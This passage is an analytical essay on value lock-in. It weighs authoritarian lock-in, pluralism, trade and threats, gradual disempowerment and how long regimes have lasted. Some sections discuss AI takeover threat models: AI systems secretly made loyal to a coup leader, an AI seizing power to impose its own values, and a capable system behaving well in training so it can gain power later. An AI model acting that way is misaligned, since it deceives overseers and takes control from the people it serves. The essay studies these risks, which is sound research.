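Uncertainty is another problem for Dichotomy. If we give some credence to a theory with two clusters and some to a theory that spreads futures out evenly, the combined distribution has plenty of futures in the middle. A defender could answer that a theory with a huge gap between the best futures and the rest should dominate our decisions, because the stakes are higher if it is true. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning would give even more weight to a gap of a hundred thousand, and more again to a gap of ten billion, so the most extreme theory would always dominate. This is a good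 reason not to let the high-stakes theory dominate, and unless it does, the strict form of Dichotomy has little support.

### A weaker claim and the choice of baseline

One critic of the paper defends a weaker claim, suggesting that most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These lock-ins would therefore count as existential catastrophes, so avoiding existential catastrophe would remain a useful rule of thumb. The critic accepts exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't.

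Losses this large are plausible if the value of a future is the product of many factors, as *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggests, because doing badly on any one factor is then enough to lose most of the value. A regime that scored 100% on nine factors and 5% on a tenth would achieve only 5% of the possible value. A regime could be kind to its human subjects and still fail in this way if it ignored the suffering of billions of digital minds. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* likewise concludes that the future could fall far short of what was achievable even if everyone alive today gets most of what they want for themselves. On that view, many futures that look wonderful would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a gamble with a 60% chance of the best kind of future and a 40% chance of extinction.

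But a free society would have to get the same ten factors right. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5–10% of its possible value in expectation. MacAskill had earlier put the figure below 1%. If a free world would average 8%, a regime that achieves 5% loses 95% compared with the best future, but only 37.5% compared with the future we would otherwise have had. The loss formula uses the second comparison. To meet the critic's standard, the regime would have to average less than 0.8%. Even a 1% chance that the ruler would come to use everything in the best possible way would put the average above that.

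So the critic's claim requires a large gap between what free societies would achieve and what despots would achieve. People who expect free societies to reason their way to something excellent should fear a permanent regime much more than people who think nearly everybody, despot or not, would waste the future.

Life need not be bleak in a future that achieves only a small fraction of the value of the best possible one. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such a future as barren or neutral.

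### Futures worse than empty

MacAskill and Assadi argue that badness, unlike goodness, has no plausible limit. They imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a vast number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. We can accept this future or take a gamble that leads either to a painless end to civilisation before the suffering starts or to the same suffering for ten times as many victims.

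If the larger hell is ten times as bad, we should take the gamble only when the chance of ending up there is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this at least fairly plausible. A hell ten times larger seems many times worse, although a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem ten times better. And however bad a hell is, making it big enough would seem to make it twice as bad.

Whether humanity's survival has positive expected value can depend on how badness is assumed to scale with suffering. Suppose badness grows in proportion to the amount of suffering, but goodness has a low ceiling, so that a happy society of a hundred billion people is close to the best possible future. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, and someone could in principle use all of them to produce suffering. The worst future would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. If the probability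 of the worst future were more than about one in 10²², the expected value of humanity's survival would be negative. MacAskill and Assadi use this result as an objection to combining these views of goodness and badness.

People whose lives were worse than nothing might choose to end them, which is a reason to think vast suffering is unlikely to arise by accident. It is a weaker reason to rule out vast suffering under a ruler who wants it, since a cruel regime could prevent suicide and create digital beings with no means of switching themselves off.

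A temporary regime can be worse than a permanent one if it gives years negative value. Suppose a normal year is worth +1 and a year under the regime is worth −10. Each year under the regime is then worth 11 less than a normal year, so d in the loss formula is 11. If the regime rules for 5% of the future and leaves no lasting damage, the loss is 0.05 × 11, or 55% of the future's value. A permanent regime that makes every year 20% worse loses only 20%.

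The cruel regime would be as bad as the permanent mild one if it lasted for 1.8% of the future, or about 18,000 years out of a million. If it lasted for about 9%, it would cancel out all the good in the remaining 91%, and the whole future would be no better than an empty one. For a thousand-year reign to be as bad as the mild permanent regime, each year would have to be worth −199. A very long tyranny can therefore be worse than a much milder permanent one, but in a future this long, a short tyranny would have to be almost unimaginably cruel to be as bad.

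### What the rulers would want

Even a small chance of a cruel ruler can account for much of the expected loss. Suppose a year without a permanent ruler is worth 1, and that 99% of potential permanent rulers would reduce this to 0.8 while 1% would reduce it to −10. The expected loss is about 31%, and the cruel 1% accounts for more than a third of it.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suggests that a person who takes over the world for himself and a small group would probably be self-obsessed and have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Humans vary greatly in how moral they are, and he thinks takeover could select very strongly from the bad end of the range. Some people also act out of sadism or revenge, which could produce a future worse than nothing.

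This selection might favour different traits when AI does most of the work. Past dictators usually had to outmanoeuvre rivals and enjoy dominating people. Someone who took power with AI might instead need technical understanding and an early grasp of the stakes. A report by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, summarised in the post *AI-enabled coups*, identifies the leaders of AI projects as likely culprits, alongside heads of state and military officials. In its fictional example, the head of a US government project secretly makes AI systems loyal to himself because he fears that the Pentagon will weaponise his technology. He later takes over, promising "a more rational governance structure".

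That man is arrogant, but he doesn't seem to be a sadist. If rulers like him are typical, we should worry more about a well-ordered world built on one person's mistakes than about endless torture. But nobody has observed a takeover of this kind, and heads of state with a more traditional appetite for power would have access to the same technology.

A ruler's character would also matter more than it did in the past. In *46*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025), Davidson points out that people who want to seize power today need many others to help them. They have to offer justifications that their supporters can accept, and some officials will refuse to carry out the worst orders. Sufficiently capable AI systems could replace these people and object to far fewer orders.

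Total security would also change a ruler's incentives. Davidson notes that people with dark traits often behave badly because it helps them get ahead, and a world leader surrounded by abundance would have less reason to mistreat anyone. But security would also remove reasons to behave well. In a LessWrong debate about Davidson's article, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader pointed out that conquerors have usually had practical reasons to get along with some other humans. This reader found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, including AI systems.

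Another reader replied that most human desires beyond physical needs are about other people. Whether someone wants unconditional love or wants everyone to cower, they want real people to exist. The first reader doubted that this would protect anyone, since AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans. Even if the second reader is right about human desires, someone who wants people to exist could still treat them terribly.

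A more hopeful argument in the same debate is that power-hungry people rarely have strong preferences about distant galaxies, so a dictator might make life awful for those around him while most of the universe turned out fairly well. Critics answered that many people have strong and sometimes ugly views about how everyone should live, and that a ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible might convert all reachable matter into stores of energy. The hopeful argument is therefore strongest for a vain ruler who has no ideology, has no use for distant resources, and would let others have them.

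Rulers might also improve. Someone who seized power to prevent a catastrophe, and who recognised how little they understood about ethics, could set up institutions for open debate and later hand over control. A case D regime would then move closer to case B. But the subjects couldn't make this happen. It would depend on the ruler's humility, and humble people seem unlikely to be the ones who take over the world.

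A population designed to approve of its ruler would also put less pressure on the regime to change. Forethought observes that much past moral progress came from groups who campaigned for themselves through protest, strikes and persuasion. Digital beings designed to enjoy their servitude and never complain would not campaign. A galaxy of happy servants might be very good if only pleasant experience matters, but it might be a moral disaster if autonomy matters as well. The regime's d could therefore be small or large depending on the moral theory.

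### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

An AI system might also take over for itself and permanently impose its own values. Davidson tentatively leans towards thinking this would be less bad than takeover by a human, but says his article is a rough research note in which he has limited confidence.

He considers the AI systems of early 2025 nicer, more patient and less selfish than most humans, and he attributes this to training. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people often still benefit from it. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor an AI system much more closely than society can monitor a person. He therefore expects a typical AI system to live up to human moral standards better than a typical human.

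The comparison should be between an AI system that takes over and a human who takes over. An AI takeover would show that something had gone badly wrong in training, and since we know less about the values of future AI than about those of humans, the result could be very bad. Davidson thinks a takeover would mainly be evidence that the AI system is unwilling to accept human control and respect the law, and only moderate evidence that its other values are bad. It might seize power to pursue aims that humans would broadly recognise as good, whereas a human who seizes power probably has unusually bad character. Davidson also expects humans to make more disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats, although he accepts that a human who followed AI advice could avoid them.

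He raises a serious doubt about his own argument. Developers may train future systems mostly on tasks that can be scored automatically, such as software engineering, and spend a smaller share of training on making them kind and honest. This might give the systems drives such as making constant progress or never wasting resources. An AI system that reshaped the universe to satisfy those drives might create almost nothing of value to us.

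Several readers thought this doubt was decisive. One argued that Davidson is right only if alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have the values their developers intend, turns out to be easy. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affects how bad a takeover would be, or only how likely it is. The reader said it affects both, because if alignment is harder, the AI system that takes over will probably have worse values. Another pointed out that trained systems often learn goals quite different from those their trainers wanted. A third argued that a capable system would behave well in training whatever its goals, to gain power later, so its good behavior would be little evidence of what its goals are.

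Readers also disagreed about extinction. Several thought AI takeover was much more likely than human takeover to cause it, because hardly any human wants humanity to die out. One thought that even a horrible human regime would be far better than extinction, since survivors might someday build something better. This argument is strong if the regime could end, but much weaker if it is permanent. Extinction would be better than a permanent regime that fills the world with suffering, and a human ruler is more likely than an AI to be deliberately cruel.

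The disagreement over whether human or AI takeover would be worse depends heavily on how hard alignment is, and nobody in the debate had direct evidence about the values of an AI system capable of taking over. Davidson makes a fair case that human takeover carries more risk of futures worse than nothing. He doesn't show that it would be worse on average, and one reader of his arguments thought human takeover would probably be better, with significant uncertainty.

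Later in 2025, Davidson told Filan that AI-enabled coups were perhaps the second most important risk after AI takeover, but that additional work on coups mattered more because fewer people were working on them. This is consistent with his earlier view, since a risk's importance depends on how likely it is as well as how bad it would be.

The comparison matters because a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader supposed that a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If a human takeover ended the race to build more powerful AI, making a human takeover more likely would seem good to anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10%.

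One author replied that a successful coup would be evidence about alignment. If AI systems powerful enough to seize a country handed it to the person who gave the orders, they were probably well under control, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. If the chance of takeover in such worlds was only 3%, the coup would sacrifice 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 3%. The reader's 10% figure is a guess, and it assumes a fairly mild ruler. Another participant doubted that a successful coup would be much reassurance, because AI systems with goals of their own might keep a human leader in office only while he was useful to them.

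## Whether surviving pluralism would limit the loss

If an authoritarian bloc permanently controls part of the world, people elsewhere can still do something good with the rest. This is why, in the earlier example, a permanent regime that held a fifth of the world reduced the future's value by 18% instead of 90%.

The 18% figure assumes that everyone outside the bloc does as well as a free world would have done. But other autocrats might rule there, or free people might waste their resources. The bloc could also do worse than waste its share. If it fills a fifth of the world with misery, and that misery is four times as bad per unit of resources as the rest of the world is good, it cancels out everything the others achieve. Whether pluralism limits the loss depends on what each surviving power would do with its share, and on what would have happened if one of them had taken everything.

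### A split compared with a lottery

Suppose five groups have a claim on the world's resources. If one group had all the resources, it would use them in the best possible way and achieve a value of 1. Each of the other four would achieve only 0.1 with the same resources. (The numbers here and in the variations below are illustrative.) If the groups split the resources equally, the total value is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/5, or 0.28. If they instead hold a lottery in which each group has an equal chance of getting everything, there is a 20% chance of 1 and an 80% chance of 0.1, so the expected value is also 0.28.

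Division alone therefore doesn't reduce the expected loss, but it makes the result more certain. The divided world is sure to lose 72% of the possible value, while the lottery has a one-in-five chance of losing nothing and a four-in-five chance of losing 90%. The two expected losses are equal whenever value is linear in resources (twice the resources produce twice the value) and each group's chance of winning equals its share in the split.

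A contest for world power probably wouldn't be a fair lottery. If ruthlessness helps, and the best group has only a 5% chance of winning, a single winner yields 0.145 on average, about half as much as the equal split. The likely character of people who seize power makes this case more plausible. But if good institutions made the best group richer and more inventive, and so gave it a 50% chance, a single winner would yield 0.55 on average. Anyone who cared only about expected value would then prefer the contest.

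Diminishing returns favour the divided world over the lottery. If value is capped at 0.2 on this scale, the divided world reaches the cap. The lottery has a one-in-five chance of reaching it and otherwise yields 0.1, so it averages 0.12, or 60% of the divided world's value.

A ceiling on value can also make a single winner better than a divided world, if one group produces suffering. Suppose goods can add at most 1 to the value of the future, bads can subtract at most 1, and a fifth of the world's resources is enough to reach either limit. If four groups produce goods and one produces suffering, the divided world reaches both limits and has a total value of 0. In the lottery, the group that produces suffering has a one-in-five chance of winning, so the expected value is 0.6. People who hold this view of value have reason to fear a world in which every value system survives somewhere.

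Values can also change after the division. Forethought argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, which a world dictator could avoid. If one of the four mediocre groups came to share the best group's values, the divided world's total would rise from 0.28 to 0.46. But having several powers doesn't ensure debate between them. Each could keep out foreign arguments and design its next generation to hold approved opinions. People might use future technology to give themselves unshakeable faith in a religion or a party, perhaps under pressure from their neighbours. Contact between groups could also spread bad ideas, including some so catchy that almost anyone who considers them adopts them.

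### Trade between groups that want different things

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats trade between people with different moral views as the most likely route to a very good future, if such futures are hard to reach. In its simplest example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better as a result.

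The gains could be far larger when groups divide up space. Forethought imagines one group with fairly ordinary moral views, which wants a pleasant utopia in the Milky Way, and a group of utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it is. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 galaxies with equal resources. The ordinary group gets 99% of what it wants from the Milky Way and 1% from all the other galaxies combined, while the utilitarians value every galaxy equally. If each group owns half of every galaxy, each gets 50% of what it wants. If the utilitarians then swap their half of the Milky Way for the other group's half of every other galaxy, the ordinary group gets 99% and the utilitarians get 99.9%. Even if the utilitarians start with only a tenth of each galaxy, a similar swap raises them from 10% to 99.9% and the ordinary group from 90% to 99%.

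Trade like this raises the value of the split above that of the lottery, because a group that has taken everything has nobody left to trade with. In the example of the five groups, suppose the best group cares about digital minds and the other four are indifferent to them. The best group might give the others a tenth of its resources in return for treating their digital minds well, and this might triple the value of what the others produce, from 0.1 to 0.3. The divided world would then be worth about 0.43, while the expected value of the lottery would still be 0.28.

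Groups could also trade because they differ in how patient they are, how much risk they accept, or which natural resources they want. Some could share resources instead of swapping them. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise, and each would get nearly everything it wanted from the same resources. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to remove many of today's obstacles to trade, since it could find deals with little effort and make contracts that nobody can break.

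Groups have much less to gain from compromise when their preferences are linear in resources and each wants something very specific. If one group wants to fill the universe with one kind of experience and another wants a different kind, any compromise probably gives each little more than it could have produced alone. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two groups that both value worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group of environmentalists.

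This matters because very rich groups might satisfy all their other wants and have only linear ones left. How well the future goes would then depend on how much the groups with good values own before trading starts. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of those competing for the bulk of the universe. Not all of them would agree about what is good.

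Concentrated power reduces even that share. Suppose one person in 1,000 would, after enough thought, come to hold the best values. If ten people chosen at random control the world, there is about a 1% chance that any of them would. If ten million people share power, about 10,000 of them would, and they would have some power to bargain with. This is a reason to care about how many people hold power within each bloc as well as how many blocs there are. If five dictators each controlled a bloc, they could trade with one another, but there might be nobody among them who wanted anything worthwhile.

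Separate owners can also neglect things that they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In a simple example, 100 groups each have one unit of resources. Each group gets a benefit of 1 from spending its unit on itself, and 0.05 from every unit that anyone spends on ending factory farming. Acting alone, every group spends on itself. If all 100 make a binding agreement to fund the moral cause, each gets 5 instead of 1. A single ruler with the same tastes and all 100 units would get 100 from spending on himself and only 5 from funding the moral cause, so he would not fund it. In this example, pluralism is therefore better than a single ruler only if the groups can coordinate.

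How they coordinate also matters. Under majority rule, most people could ban something they care little about but a minority values highly. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit even though some people value them highly and they are arguably not very harmful to society. A world parliament that could ban minority projects everywhere might lose much of the benefit of pluralism, even without a dictator. Timing matters too, because people who don't yet know what they would want after long reflection might agree to follow some fair process of reflection, but would have less reason to agree once they knew.

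### War and threats

The danger that several powers can destroy what they are competing for also gives them a reason to compromise. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) suggests that agents with different values may do better in expectation by striking a deal than by fighting for everything. If two equally strong powers fight a war that destroys 20% of the world's resources, each can expect to end up with 40% of the original total, compared with 50% from an even, peaceful split.

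They might fight anyway, or race to build dangerous technology before a rival does. If division and a single winner are otherwise equally good, any extra risk of destruction makes the single winner better. In the example where trade raises the value of the divided world to 0.43, division is still better if the extra risk of losing everything is below about 34%. But the struggle to become the single winner could also be very destructive, and a fair comparison has to include that risk.

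Threats are a less familiar problem. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a vast number of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for doing good. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. Groups with good values may be especially easy to exploit, because they care about many potential victims and may be unwilling to make such threats themselves.

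Even a few executed threats could do enormous damage if bad things can be much worse than good things are good. Forethought supposes that groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If good and bad things have equal weight, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98, a loss of two points out of 100. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

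Whether trade is likely to produce a mostly great future, one that achieves most of the value it could have had, depends on the correct moral view and on whether groups carry out threats. Forethought's conclusions are roughly these:

| Correct moral view | Prospects if groups carry out some threats | Prospects if threats can be prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, goods can offset bads, and bads don't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
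| Value has a ceiling, goods can offset bads, but bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, and goods can't offset bads | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than nothing | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads don't weigh much more | Unlikely, unless the view fits unusually well with what others want | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

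A divided world worth 0.43 would fall short of a mostly great future, which is a demanding standard, but it would still be better than a lottery worth 0.28. Judging by the table, though, preventing threats could matter as much as preserving pluralism, at least for people who think value has a ceiling.

Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth. Little public research on them exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Laws against blackmail and extortion offer some precedent for preventing threats, but existing law allows some that destroy value, and it may be hard to define objectively which threats to forbid. A world dictator would face no threats from rival powers, but he might cause suffering for other reasons.

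### Whether a division would last

Pluralism limits a permanent loss only if it lasts. It could last under defence dominance, when holding territory is much easier than taking it, because a weak power can then survive next to a strong one. On Earth, defence dominance has never been permanent. Castles and trench warfare favoured defenders for a time, but attackers eventually overcame both. For pluralism to last indefinitely this way, defence would have to keep its advantage up to and beyond technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can.

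Distances between stars might give defenders this lasting advantage. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that attackers would struggle to hit specific targets from light-years away, and that defenders could surround themselves with protective clouds of dust. Defenders could also threaten to destroy the resources an attacker wanted, though carrying out this threat would make the future worse. Nobody has tested these ideas, and a technology we can't yet imagine might favour the attacker.

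If star systems are easy to defend, the way groups first divide them could determine who owns them for the rest of history. Under a finders-keepers rule, the most powerful groups at the start of settlement would take nearly everything, and in an auction the richest would. A fairer procedure might give more groups a share, but it could also rest on mistaken principles, and nobody could easily correct it later. Owners might sell or give away some star systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

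A stable division that included an authoritarian bloc would therefore itself be a lock-in (case C). The same defence dominance that protects free societies from the bloc would also protect the bloc from anyone who wants to rescue its subjects. Each group's share of resources matters even when no single change in the shares would count as preventing an existential catastrophe. In the five-group example without trade, moving 1% of all resources from a mediocre group to the best one raises the total value of the future from 0.28 to 0.289, or about 3%.

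Space settlement might begin soon after AI transforms the economy. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach, at close to the speed of light. The craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. A division might also hold on Earth, even if defence had no natural advantage over attack. Countries could sign a treaty and have AGI systems enforce it, provided each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey the treaty.

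### How a lead in AI could end the balance of power

One power might win before any of these protections exist. AI systems that improve AI could make progress faster and faster, so that even a small lead soon became decisive. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If AI capabilities double every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capabilities double every month, the leader's systems are 64 times as capable. Forethought expects one country or group of allies to become far more powerful than all others, even if no small group seizes control. It thinks the winner would then probably act to protect its position.

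Defence dominance in space could preserve pluralism if several powers of similar strength begin settlement together. But if one power already dominates Earth, it could claim nearly every star system first, and the defenders' advantage would then make its monopoly permanent.

Superintelligence could also end the balance of power within countries. Democracy depends on no official being strong enough to defeat all the others together. Suppose a government research agency builds the first superintelligent AI and its director decides to keep control of it. The president could order soldiers to seize the data centres, and the legislature could pass a law requiring the director to hand them over, but neither would help if the AI could defeat the army. It would then make little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship had built the AI, because everyone else's freedom would depend on the goodwill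 of whoever controlled it.

Pluralism might survive in two ways. AI might advance slowly and spread widely, so that no new generation of systems could overpower all the existing ones. But advanced systems are expensive, companies have reasons to keep them to themselves, and wide access makes misuse easier. Or developers might build an AI that protects democracy and refuses any order to overthrow it. Such an AI would also have to refuse attempts to change this goal, so a mistake in its design could be impossible to fix. It might also prevent people from ever replacing democracy with something better.

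The argument that a large AI lead would end pluralism depends on the leader being able and willing to turn better AI into military victory before others catch up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to conquer the world. A leading alliance might also contain several powers that restrain one another. But an AI lead could be safer to exploit than a nuclear monopoly if it allowed a country to disarm its rivals without a major war, and a single ruler willing to do so would be enough to end pluralism.

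### Many institutions but little human influence

People could lose control of the future even if no state conquers the others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary competition could cause this without a coup or a rebellion by AI systems. States, firms and elections could all continue while what people wanted affected them less and less.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so firms depend on human labour and human customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can resist. If AI does the work, firms would no longer need to pay people, and governments could tax AI profits instead of wages. AI police could also predict and suppress unrest. They compare this with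 rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

In the milder version, people might still live well. They receive an income from investments or the state, enjoy good public services and keep the right to vote. But politicians rely on AI to advise them and to write and carry out laws, and more and more economic activity has nothing to do with human wishes. In the harsher version, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic needs.

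Pluralism among states could make the loss worse. A country that kept people in charge of its economy and army might fall behind one that gave more control to AI. Its government would then have to give AI more control too, or become less powerful. Firms would face the same pressure. If some countries held out, the world's strongest economies might end up in the countries where people had the least influence. States and firms with different values would be under pressure to make similar choices, even if they looked independent.

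Kulveit and colleagues think the checks between institutions, such as governments regulating firms and voters restraining governments, could fail, because the influence institutions have on one another can work against people as easily as for them. Firms can lobby for weaker laws, for example. Solving one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI companies to support citizens who have lost their jobs, the citizens come to depend on the government as it stops depending on them.

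A loss of influence would not necessarily be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes low influence at one time from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. People routinely delegate decisions and keep the ability to take them back. Legal authority doesn't prove that they have this ability, because it could remain after they had lost real influence.

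Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let this happen without resisting. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account for relying on feedback that worsens the danger and omitting feedback that would slow it. People interpret new technology, form movements and oppose changes they dislike, and countries may adopt AI at different speeds. He expects this to produce reversals and sudden breaks, some before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will act on what they expect it to do.

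The criticism is persuasive for the early stages, while governments still need workers and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate. It is weaker for later stages, because Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that AI would remove this source of power. Conflict could also damage pluralism, since a government frightened by mass unrest might use AI to suppress the unrest, or one faction might win outright.

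How much competition threatens human influence also depends on how easily a society can defend itself. A society that will be conquered if it falls behind has little choice but to copy its most efficient rivals, whatever its people value. But if even a poor and slow society can hold its territory, it can keep people in charge and accept being less efficient. Strong defence would therefore keep several powers in existence and give each of them some freedom to act on its own values. Whether ordinary people could use that freedom would depend on who governed them.

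## How long authoritarian regimes have lasted and what ended them

A regime would have a 1% chance of lasting a million years if its yearly risk of collapse were five in a million. Real autocracies have faced yearly risks thousands of times higher. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and Communist rule in Russia lasted about 74. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, concludes in an overview of totalitarianism that no oppressive regime has yet lasted unchanged for more than about a century.

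### Rulers, regimes and spells of autocracy

How long autocracy lasts depends on whether one counts the time under one ruler, under one regime, or under autocratic rule of any kind. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group leaders come from and whose interests can constrain them. A regime in this sense can outlive its ruler. Egypt's regime continued after Islamic extremists killed President Anwar Sadat and Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, replaced him. A country can also change regimes without becoming any freer, as Iran did in 1979 when clerics replaced the Shah.

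The three political scientists identified 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They counted a regime as ended if an opponent won a competitive election and took office, a different regime replaced it by force, or the ruling group itself changed the rules about who could lead.

The median authoritarian regime lasted 14 years. Rulers lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and about half of dictatorships survived the dictator's fall. Unbroken spells of autocracy, which end only when a democracy begins, lasted a median of 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy.

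The figure for regimes is probably the most useful of these for value lock-in, because a new ruling group often brings different values. But a country often doesn't recover when a regime ends. More than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of changes of leader led to democracy. The loss formula doesn't account for the second regime that followed in many countries, which had its own d.

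These medians also depend on judgments about what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, use a similar definition but set a lower threshold for change. They treat the Shah's Iran as several regimes, because the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953 changed who really governed. In the countries and years that both datasets cover, they count 925 regimes, including democracies, while Geddes and her co-authors count 487. By Djuve, Knutsen and Wig's standard, the typical regime is much shorter-lived.

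The type of regime makes a large difference. About 13% of military regimes, in which officers rule collectively, ended each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies, although many weaker monarchies had already fallen in the first decades after the Second World War. The median duration was eight years for military regimes and for "personalist" ones, in which one person controls policy and appointments without a strong party or officer corps to restrain him. Autocracies run through a dominant party last about twice as long as others, according to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of a later book by the same three political scientists.

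*Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018) finds that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led regimes end sooner. A strongman may be able to hold a divided army together, but in a party state he weakens the organisation that would otherwise outlive him.

If the yearly risks stayed constant, they would imply these chances of lasting 50 years, the length of the national autocracy in case A:

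| Group | Chance per year that the regime ends | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Military regimes | about 13% | about 0.1% |
| All autocratic regimes | about 5% (calculated from the 14-year median) | about 8% |
| Monarchies | about 2% | about 36% |

Some regimes are much safer than the average for their type. The Tokugawa government of Japan, which Djuve and her co-authors date from 1615, lasted about 250 years. At a 5% risk of ending each year, only about one regime in 240,000 would last that long, and there have been nowhere near that many. We therefore shouldn't take seriously the estimate that a regime has about a one in 600 million chance of lasting a thousand years, which assumes a risk of 2% a year. Averages over many regimes are a poor guide to the most durable ones, which matter most for the expected loss.

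### What brought them down

Svolik (2012) writes that a dictator has to worry about both the population and the elites who share power with him. The elites have been the greater danger. Djuve and her co-authors recorded how more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds ended between 1789 and 2016. Coups were the most common ending, counting palace and party coups as well as military ones. Next came changes that the rulers themselves directed, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. The natural death of a leader was the rarest ending.

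Counts of coups vary with the definition. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a working manuscript, cites one dataset in which coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits by leaders from 1945 to 2015, and another that lists 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024. By either count, the people closest to a ruler are a major threat to him.

Many rulers also have good reason to fight rather than give up power. Geddes and her co-authors found that 69% of personalist dictators went into exile, went to prison or died violently after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. More than 80% of personalist regime breakdowns involved force. Military regimes more often negotiated an exit, since officers can return to their military careers. Nearly three-quarters of unforced endings led to democracy, but fewer than one in five forced endings did. This comparison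 is unadjusted, and democracy may be easier to build in the kinds of countries where rulers negotiate.

Revolts tend to come in waves. About a fifth of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, when revolution spread across Europe, and the rate was almost as high just after each of the world wars. Between 1880 and the First World War, only 1–5% of regimes broke down each year. Regimes were more likely to fall in poor countries, countries with shrinking economies, and countries partway between autocracy and democracy. Regimes in the last group may be vulnerable because they allow opponents to organise but give them no fair way to win.

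Foreign powers have ended regimes by conquest. The Allies conquered Nazi Germany, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after it had lasted about a century. The example of a foreign society can also end a regime. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Of the 16 communist regimes in power in 1988, only five survived the next few years.

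The influence of new technologies and ideas is harder to measure. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that farming brought people together in larger groups and so favoured hierarchy over equality, and that printing helped Protestantism spread. Changes like these take generations. When they bring down a government, datasets record the ending as a rebellion, a war or a reform, so the statistics on endings probably understate how much ideas matter.

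Such categories also obscure the role of rulers' own mistakes. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and found that theories in which rulers deliberately give up or share power could explain at most about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, rulers appear to have been trying to prevent democracy but made mistakes that weakened them, such as calling elections. If this is right, many autocracies that fell could have lasted longer if they had been run more competently.

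### Stalin, Mao and the problem of succession

A regime's values can change while the regime survives. After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people, but the Communist Party stayed in power until 1991. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan gave these examples on Econlib (2005), in a preview of his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries.

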